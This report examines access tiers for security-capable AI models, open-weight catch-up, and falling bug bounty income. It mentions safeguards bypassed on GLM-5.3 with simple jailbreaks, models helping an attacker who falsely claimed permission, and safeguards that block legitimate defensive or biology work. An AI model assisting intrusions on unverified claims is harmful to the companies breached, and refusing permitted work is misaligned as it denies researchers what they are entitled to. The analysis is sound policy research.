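An individual applying for Defense Access must have a paid plan, show a government photo ID and describe their work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Six months before the October revision, only about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model, so being able to apply is a large change for independent experts.

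Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must prove that the company has a security program, for instance with an independent audit or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and show its skill through certifications, published work or a past test report. The organization must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and restricts what their network can connect to.

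For Specialized Access, an organization must also manage its devices centrally and protect them against malicious software. It must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

Suppose a freelance bug hunter suspects a memory error in a browser. With Defense Access, the hunter can ask Mythos to confirm the error and judge how serious it is. Anthropic explicitly allows independent bug bounty work. But writing an exploit that takes over the machine, to prove the danger beyond doubt, counts as exploit development and needs Red Team Access. If a bounty program pays extra for such proof, the hunter has to write the exploit alone or use another model. An employee on a bank's approved team could ask Mythos to write it, even if that employee is less skilled than the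 hunter.

Working for paying clients is also harder because it needs a second approval. The first covers work on a person's own systems and independent bounty hunting. In the application for the second, Anthropic asks for the name of a company officer who will sign off, so it seems to have written the form with firms in mind.

A freelancer might get around some of this by registering a company. A testing firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent credit in its own name in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without such a credit or an equivalent needs at least two certified testers, which rules out a person working alone. The freelancer's company would still have to meet the security requirements, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone with the right evidence.

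### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse defensive work less often. To get Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that confirms who is signing in). Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive work, such as authorized break-in tests.

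Blue restricts an independent researcher's choice of models as well as tasks. With Blue alone, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refuse less, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra refuses as much as it does without Blue. With its safeguards off, Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network for a median of $168. An independent researcher can afford that, but can't apply for the tier that would loosen those safeguards.

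OpenAI has reserved its best security model, GPT-6 Cyber, for an even smaller group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the model went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, who need separate approval. According to OpenAI, it does better than GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI officials also told reporters about 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

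If antirez is right that extra runs can't replace a better model, excluded researchers can't make up the difference by spending more on the models they are allowed to use. OpenAI also warns customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, so even rich companies may be excluded.

People with access may worry about what the developer learns from them. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if the user had opted out of sharing data. Some researchers were angry because they thought OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar loss for employees whose recorded work is used to train a model. Because the notice concerned personal accounts, it mattered most to people with no employer to negotiate for them.

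Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that OpenAI had since clarified the policy. He said members could still opt out of training, and OpenAI would use the collected data only to prevent abuse. This answers the main complaint if OpenAI keeps to it, but researchers can't easily check whether it does. The record of a successful exploit could help train a filter to recognize attacks or a model to carry them out.

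Anthropic also keeps data from people in its program, with exemptions for some organizations. An independent expert who finds a zero-day with Mythos therefore has to trust Anthropic with it before the software's maker knows about the flaw.

### Patches without prompts

Some products give customers a strong model's output without direct access to the model. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Customers choose the code and receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they cannot prompt Mythos. Anthropic is also working with other security companies on products that run Mythos in the background and deliver only a patch or an alert.

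Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer the model. Someone who can only receive a patch can't ask for an exploit. But a patch reveals where the flaw was, and a criminal could give that information to another model. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own. That should protect private software fairly well, but anyone can copy open-source code and might try to pass it off as their own.

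Output-only access suits threshold tasks. A hospital that wants safer software needs the repair but doesn't need to use the model itself. Output-only access doesn't help bounty hunters, who search code they don't own. It could even take work from freelancers, because a company that used to pay them to review its code may buy a scan instead. Many more organizations would then benefit from expert work, while the developer would keep control of the model and independent experts would earn less.

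### Biology and chemistry

Approval for security work doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in all three tiers. When it launched Fable 5, the strongest public model, Anthropic blocked it from answering certain biology questions and had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer them instead.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a different method, in which classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the model's answer as the model writes it. If an answer looks like dangerous biology or hacking, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. If the larger model judges the answer unacceptable, the user never sees it. OpenAI also looks at patterns across an account, since it is hard to judge a person's purpose from one question. It admits that the safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work.

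Scientists are likely to run into such blocks often. A researcher developing a vaccine and someone who wants to spread a disease may both ask how a virus enters cells. In chemistry, a question about how a pesticide affects nerves can look like a question about a nerve agent. A developer can confirm who a scientist is, where they work and what they are studying, then relax the filter for that work.

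Universities and drug companies can supply this evidence fairly easily because they already have safety committees and named laboratory heads, but a serious amateur biologist usually can't. A self-taught bug hunter can point to flaws that companies have confirmed and fixed, while biology has no similar public record for people outside institutions. Blocking access by default and exempting professionals therefore gives the most help to people who already have training and excludes the amateurs who might gain the most.

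The stricter rules in biology have a good justification, because giving defenders early access is less likely to prevent harm there than in security. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and give to people.

### Who benefits from a head start

Developers argue that restricting a model protects people who never use it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, students and small clinics become safer along with its largest customers. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first eight weeks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so it wanted defenders to find the flaws first.

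Finding flaws before attackers do helps only if defenders also fix them in time. Suppose a partner finds 600 serious flaws and can fix 50 a month. A six-month head start lets it fix 300, and attackers can look for the other 300 once they have a similar model. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck.

Anthropic's head start over other developers was also short. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing and used about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI's model had safeguards, so attackers didn't necessarily gain the same ability that day. The date when an open-weight model catches up matters more to them.

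The analyst firm ABI Research calls it practical to start with the largest software and security companies, because flaws in their products could do the most damage. But it also expects the arrangement to entrench those companies' advantages. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products to many of the organizations that Glasswing left out. A startup competing with them for customers had to use weaker models for months, which put it at a disadvantage.

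Critics have a stronger case against the government's role. OpenAI complied with such restrictions but objected that they keep "the best tools" from defenders, among others. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access and refuse the other. The think tank doesn't say this has happened, and it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it complains that outsiders can't see the criteria or challenge a decision in court. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that outside testers will need more access as models improve, because they help developers find jailbreaks. Restricting access too tightly could leave safeguards weaker.

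Anthropic's published tiers are easier to defend than a secret list, since applicants at least know what to prepare. Its refusal to consider individuals for exploit writing is harder to justify. Organizations can supervise their staff, and a developer can hold a company responsible if an employee misuses the model. But a bug hunter who has responsibly reported hundreds of flaws over ten years may be a safer user than a new employee at an approved firm. A rule based partly on an individual's record could admit such people without opening the tier to everyone.

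### Counting who gets in

Neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's give the share of applicants approved. Approval rates by type of applicant would show whether independent experts get the access they may apply for. Suppose Anthropic approved 95 of 100 companies for Defense Access but only 600 of 1,000 individuals. The difference might mean that it favors companies, or only that individuals more often send in weak applications. Comparing applicants with similar records, such as the same number of confirmed vulnerabilities, would help separate these explanations, as would the reasons for each refusal.

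Approval rates exclude people whom the rules bar from applying. The effect on them depends on how often the safeguards block Defense Access users during lawful bounty work, and how often Red Team Access would allow the same requests. If the safeguards almost never block lawful work that Red Team Access would allow, individuals lose little by being kept out of the higher tier.

Glasswing's partners could help test the developers' claim about head starts by publishing, once it was safe, the dates when they found and fixed each serious flaw. If they fixed most of the flaws before attackers had comparable models, the restriction probably protected a lot of people. To test the critics' claim, someone could compare the sales of security companies that joined in April with those of similar companies that got access later. The government would have to publish its list of trusted partners and its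 reasons for choosing them before anyone could test its decisions in a similar way.

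## How fast do open-weight models catch up?

Anthropic can stop an independent bug hunter from writing exploits with Mythos, but that person can still download another company's model. Access rules therefore limit what outsiders can do only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. In security work, that has recently taken roughly four to seven months.

### Short tasks and long attacks

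In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of this lag. It gave each model 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks were suited to someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight to people with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including the one that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. For each open-weight model, it then looked for an older closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their releases.

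| | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Result on the 32-step network | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, four months older | Matched Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, five months older | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | $1.19 |

Both models come from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had since narrowed. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

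GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Small differences in reliability may also lead to large differences in success over many steps. If a failed step ends the attack, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all 32 steps in 72% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time does so in 38%. The two would look almost the same on a single short task. But AISI gives the network results less weight because it had far fewer networks than short tasks.

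### Two newer models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average and finished one run in ten. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, which puts the lag on this network at less than six months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which finished three runs in ten, less than four months before that date.

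K3 did much worse at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the weights came out in late August, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. This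 cost about $1,000 per browser version, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing.

Glasswing's first partners therefore had a head start of a little under five months, enough to repair about 235 flaws at 50 a month. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models in six to 12 months, but the first one that anybody could download came out less than three months later.

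### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of security skills. Epoch's estimate is longer than Anthropic's five months, but the two may agree, because Epoch seems to count back from its comparison in mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 was released. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which means between mid-March and mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in that period, on April 7.

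The same happens with general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a broad index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an outsider's average wait is longer than the lag on release day.

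The lag also depends on the skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, yet K3 was far behind at writing exploits. Moonshot deliberately widened this difference with K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed security data from the training material because it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Based on early figures, Ament and colleagues still thought K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. Raschka's comparison doesn't measure security separately, so it can't show whether K3.1 Pro is better.

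Another difference is which closed models count. Raschka leaves out models that the public couldn't use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Leaving those models out makes sense for a business choosing between products. But a freelancer competing with Glasswing's partners was behind as soon as the partners got Mythos Preview, before Anthropic sold something similar to everyone.

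A trend on a single index can mislead as well. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't believe this, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka, publishing on December 3, put the best open-weight model three months behind. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026. A lag of three to five months for general ability and four to seven for security seems a fair summary of the evidence.

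### What a lag of four months is worth

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts months into ability. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the lag is L months and that length doubles every D months for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With Mozilla's estimates of 4.4 months for L and 5.5 months for D, the factor is 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can manage one of about seven hours. Both can do a job that takes an afternoon, so the buyer may as well choose the cheaper one.

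The same lag matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 2.2 months, a 4.4-month lag would mean a fourfold difference in task length. Measuring the lag only in months could therefore make outsiders seem to be keeping up while the gap between their capabilities and those of the leading developers grows.

### Downloading, running and renting

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it requires enough memory to hold its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. In practice, running it takes a server with several data-center GPUs, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. GLM-5.3 is much smaller,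 at 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. With the same compression, it would fit on five such cards, but with no memory left for the computation itself. A small security firm could buy enough hardware, but most hobbyists probably wouldn't.

Models that fit on one good gaming graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that such models match the best closed ones within a year. Epoch AI's May 2026 figures suggest this was still roughly true. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch's general index in February 2026. This put it between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), which was a year older, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which was ten months older. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only a rough check.

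Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models will rent them. A hosting company runs the model on its servers and charges customers for the tokens they use, as closed-model providers do. Switching from a closed model can be easy. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach kept Anthropic's coding tool and changed only the model, using a service called OpenRouter to send the requests to Kimi K3.

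A host can see what its customers type and can refuse to serve them. But the weights of GLM-5.3 are public, so a customer refused by one host can try another, and Z.ai can't withdraw the model from all of them. Renting spreads control of the model even though companies with capital still own the servers. It also lets a hobbyist use a model that is a few months behind the best closed ones, while the models that run on a home computer are about a year behind.

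With $200, the hobbyist can afford two of AISI's network runs with Opus 4.6, four with GLM-5.2 or 168 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro made the least progress of the three, and all 168 runs may stall at the same step.

### Who gains from open weights

Open-weight models let independent experts do work that the closed programs don't let them do. A freelancer who can't get permission to write exploits with Mythos can write them with GLM-5.3, without naming a company officer or waiting for approval. The freelancer could also run the model privately and avoid showing an unreported flaw to Anthropic or OpenAI. But GLM-5.3 is roughly as good as the model Glasswing's partners had in April, and approved organizations now use better ones.

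Companies that already have access to closed models can save money by using open-weight ones. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that closed developers may struggle to justify their prices if businesses can get most of what they need from open-weight models. Open-weight models thus help prevent money once paid to experts from going to a few model makers, at least for work that doesn't need the newest model.

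Attackers also benefit from open-weight models, and they may value privacy more than the last few months of progress. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task, such as finding new flaws, holds back most cybercrime, but private agents could help with many tasks at once. Safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop this. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found much the same with the earlier GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on security and biology tasks. The model was a few months behind leading closed models in both areas and refused none of the risky tasks. Blocking biology questions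 on closed models may therefore also delay misuse by only a few months, to the extent that text alone can help with it.

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that hospitals can't change their tactics as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

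### Are access rules already moot?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Much hacking doesn't need the best model. One attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions that suggested little skill. The attacker also carelessly edited a résumé on the server used for the attacks. The models rarely objected, because the attacker claimed to have permission.

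The case shows that a low-skilled attacker can do real damage with a model several months old. It is weaker evidence about open weights, since both models were closed. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own computer, could now do the same job. That may be true for simple break-ins, but V4-Pro's poor result on AISI's network casts doubt on whether every open-weight model could.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had given a different reason not to worry. Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still mostly held this view but was nervous about it. The quiet month can't show that the restrictions were unnecessary,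 because defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws since April, and a leak would have taken away that head start.

When researchers compete for bounties, those who get a model a few months early can collect most of the money. Suppose a new closed model makes it possible to find 1,000 flaws that earn a bounty, and approved researchers find half of the remaining flaws every two months. If everyone else has to wait five months for an open-weight model that can find them, about 177 will be left. If the wait is one month, about 707 will be left. By the time the others catch up, the approved researchers may also have a newer model that can find another 1,000.

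The wait matters much less for a threshold task. A volunteer maintainer who checks a program in September instead of April still ends up with safer code, unless an attacker found the flaws first. So once open weights are available, access rules have almost no effect on who will ever have an ability, though they can still determine who has it first.

Open-weight models may not keep catching up, because that depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best work. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, and Moonshot reduced its model's skills. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover model weights, open-weight models could fall further behind in security even while staying a few months behind in general ability. If nothing changes,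 by about mid-2027 people should be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest network.

### Dates that would settle it

Glasswing's partners could give GLM-5.3 the original code for the serious flaws they found with Mythos Preview and see which it also finds. Suppose it finds 400 of 1,000. If the partners had fixed 360 of those before late August, the restriction gave defenders the time they needed. If they had fixed only 80, attackers with the open weights could still have found the other 320, and the head start would have protected few people.

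Bounty programs could test how much closed models' lead matters by asking researchers which model helped them find each flaw. If a lead of a few months decides who gets paid, the share of bounties going to users of open-weight models should rise after each major open release and fall when approved researchers get a better closed model. If that share barely changes, the model's age matters less than the user's skill or budget.

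## What has happened to independent vulnerability researchers?

Freelance bug hunters have been competing with AI agents since at least 2025. In 2026, several of the programs that pay them closed, cut their rewards or demanded stronger proof, but the total payouts reported by HackerOne and Microsoft rose.

### An AI system in first place

In 2025, an agent built by the startup XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, which scores bug hunters on the number and severity of the flaws they report. TechSpot reported that its score was nearly 25% higher than the best human's. Waisman (2025), writing for the company in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced that the agent had then topped the world ranking for the second quarter.

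The agent scored websites on how promising they looked as targets, attacked the highest-scoring ones and passed each suspected flaw to a separate checker. When the agent reported a way to make a site run an attacker's script, for example, the checker opened the site in a browser to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist who worked on the system, credited its success to checks like this, which test for a flaw without relying on a language model (NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). XBOW's staff still helped interpret the rules of each bounty program and reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

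The company sent nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* lists what became of most of them.

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Already reported by someone else | 208 |
| Noted, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 158 |

Program owners had accepted about half of the 886 reports they had decided on, which contradicts XBOW's statement that owners had confirmed every report as a real security problem. Some of the reports they did not accept described real flaws of a type that the program's rules excluded.

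If the duplicates were real flaws, other hunters had already reported about a third of the real flaws that XBOW found (208 of 641). Overlap on that scale makes bug hunting very competitive. It doesn't show that AI has made it more so, because XBOW gave no comparable figure for human hunters.

First place on HackerOne is also a poor guide to income. Most of XBOW's 303 accepted reports went to disclosure programs, which usually pay nothing. In a Hacker News discussion, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, a commenter called hinterlands pointed out that most programs on the platform pay little and don't attract the best people. The ranking also rewards volume, which favors an agent that can work without stopping. Program owners rated 524 of XBOW's reports from the last 90 days as medium severity and only 54 as critical. XBOW had shown that an agent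 could do a great deal of ordinary bug hunting, but not that it could match the best hunters on the hardest flaws.

The company soon stopped competing for a high ranking because, Waisman explained, its system does the most good when customers run it before they release their software. That decision may hurt bounty hunters more than the ranking did, because they can't collect bounties for flaws that developers fix before release.

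### Closures and price cuts

In March 2026, Google changed the rules of the program that pays for flaws in its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. It said AI-generated reports were flooding the program. Some reports invented a way to trigger a flaw, and others described real coding errors that hardly affected security. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), the company wanted its reviewers to concentrate on the most serious threats. Under the new rules, described in Rudra's *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher reporting a memory error in one of the more important projects had to trigger it with one of the project's existing fuzzing tests or point to a fix that the maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google stopped paying for flaws in the code of its less important projects,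 though it still paid up to $3,133.70 for flaws in how it built and distributed some of them.

At the end of March, the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking reports. This HackerOne program, funded by software companies, had rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software since 2012 and had paid out more than $1.5 million. Four-fifths of the money went to finding flaws and one-fifth to repairing them. HackerOne said AI was now uncovering flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on this money and stopped paying rewards.

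Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bug bounty payments soon afterwards. It blamed a large number of invalid AI-generated reports (heise online's *Due to AI*). Researchers can still get public credit for a real flaw, but they have to verify it by hand and send screenshots.

That spring Google also cut its rewards for Chrome. It had received more Chrome reports by March than in all of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, and it wanted hunters to look for flaws that its internal AI tools were missing. Google now pays $500 for a memory error, multiplied if attackers can easily reach it or do a lot with it. Researchers noticed that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been (SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). Google no longer pays for long explanations, because its own tools can explain a bug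 and suggest a fix.

For Android, however, Google raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, as it gave priority to flaws that AI tools find hard. To earn it, a researcher must take over the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the owner, and keep control of it. Google still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome.

In July, GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private one. Hale (2026) links the change to AI-generated reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше. GitHub меняет правила игры с 27 июля* that GitHub halved its rewards from July 27 and that some bounty hunters can still earn $30,000 for a flaw.

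Then Google suspended most of its open-source bug bounty. As of October 1, 2026, it no longer accepts reports of "product vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the programs themselves, according to its rules page. In a public notice, the company blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still pays up to $31,337 for reports of flaws in how it builds and distributes the software. It also pays $100 to $15,000 for a repair that has stayed in a project for a month.

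Poireault (2026) says in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the program is suspended until 2027. But Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, so the suspension could last longer.

### False reports and surplus true ones

Google's open-source program and Nextcloud blamed false reports for changes to their bounties, and the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl gave the same reason when they stopped paying bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty closed because hunters were finding too many real flaws, and Google cut Chrome's rewards largely because its own tools were finding the same flaws as outside researchers. GitHub's changes could be due to either false reports or real findings.

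False reports hurt good hunters because the money companies spend checking them reduces what they can pay for real ones. Suppose a real report is worth $3,000 to a company, and checking any report costs $150. If one in five is real, the company spends $750 on checking for each real flaw and can pay its finder up to $2,250. If only one in 20 is real, checking uses up the whole $3,000. Even a hunter who is always right then earns nothing, because the company can't tell in advance which reports are that hunter's.

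Better filtering could bring these bounties back. HackenProof, another bounty platform, already processes 70% of its reports without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). If a check costs $15 instead of $150, the company in the example spends $300 on checks for each real flaw when 19 of every 20 reports are false.

A surplus of valid reports lowers the value of finding flaws, and filtering out false reports doesn't change that. A project with a long list of flaws to fix has little reason to pay for a report of another, unless the new flaw is worse than the ones it already knows about.

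Google's notice gives no figures, so its explanation is hard to check. Bug hunters sent the open-source program 192 reports in 2025, and Google paid for 62 of them, according to heise online's *Google*. About two-thirds of reports earned nothing even before the flood of reports, though a true report may not qualify for a reward. If Google restores the rewards once it has a better filter, false reports were probably the main problem, but if it still pays only for repairs, it no longer thinks finding these flaws is worth paying for.

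### Where payouts grew

The open-source program, whose closure attracted a lot of attention, paid just under $330,000 in 2025, about 2% of Google's bounties. Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers that year, compared with $11.8 million to 660 the year before. The average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Most of this happened before agents became good at writing exploits, so it is weak evidence about how agents have affected researchers' income. However, Google expected to pay even more in 2026, despite the cuts to Chrome's rewards.

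Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, according to *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, cites a 26% rise in payouts as evidence that AI is not pushing researchers aside. In a HackerOne survey that Sprague described to Zorz, 68% of researchers said AI had moved them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% said business logic flaws were the fastest-growing category. These flaws are mistakes in how a service is meant to work, such as a refund process that lets a customer claim the same refund twice.

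HackerOne has a stake in showing that human bug hunters are still worth paying, and its survey probably missed those who had quit. If AI caused half of all hunters to quit and the rest moved to harder bugs, a survey of those who remained would still look very encouraging.

Some of the growth may come from new targets. The number of HackerOne programs that cover AI systems doubled in two years, and valid reports of flaws in those systems rose 222%. A chatbot that leaks customers' data creates work for hunters whether or not they use AI. HackerOne's total may also include payments to companies like XBOW, which said it would keep testing its newest features on the platform.

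### Who gets the money

A platform's total payouts can rise while most of its full-time hunters lose income. For example, a hypothetical platform pays $10 million in one year, with 100 full-timers earning $64,000 each and 900 part-timers earning $4,000 each. The next year it pays $12.6 million, a rise of 26%. Twenty of the full-timers now earn $300,000 each and the other 80 earn $30,000 each, while 2,100 part-timers earn $2,000 each. More people are earning money, but four-fifths of the full-timers have lost more than half of their income.

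Nothing published shows that this has happened, though Sprague says the growth "isn't evenly shared" and that easy findings pay less. Google's figures show some concentration even in 2025. The four hacking events in Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* were invitation-only and paid about $2.9 million, 17% of the year's rewards. Two people shared credit for a Chrome attack that earned $250,000, nearly 7% of what Google paid for Chrome flaws that year, when more than 100 researchers received rewards.

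Newcomers also wait longer because HackerOne now looks first at reports from people with a record of valid, reproducible findings that nobody else had reported. Sprague says a talented newcomer can still climb quickly because the record depends on quality, not seniority. That may be difficult for a newcomer who relies on a popular agent. If a third of the newcomer's real findings are duplicates, as XBOW's may have been, those findings earn nothing and don't improve the record.

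Even so, the rule probably helps honest amateurs in the long run, because without it a careful beginner's first report might sit in the queue behind a hundred that nobody had checked.

The security company Root Evidence expects human research to become "harder, rarer, and more specialized again". Its *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* argues that as agents remove the obvious flaws, only those that take patience and unusual knowledge to find will be left. The author guesses that clearing the existing backlog will take at least a decade, and doubts that AI will invent new kinds of attack before people do. This forecast is more hopeful than Ptacek's, in which agents take over most of the work, but it is hopeful for only a few people. Root Evidence says that hundreds of thousands of people now take part in bug bounties, and a market for rare flaws can't support nearly that many.

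The best-paid work also increasingly depends on tools that individuals can't get. Chrome pays more for reports that prove what an attacker could do, and Android's top rewards require a complete attack. Anthropic and OpenAI let only organizations use their models to write exploits, so a freelancer may be competing with a company's team that has a better model.

### Attackers as amateurs

Changes to bounty program rules don't keep newcomers out of cybercrime, because criminals don't need a program to accept their findings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more attacks by AI agents since September 2026 (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers steer a model through a break-in with free or cheap software that its makers intended for authorized testing. They run the software on inexpensive open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers (Martin,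 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

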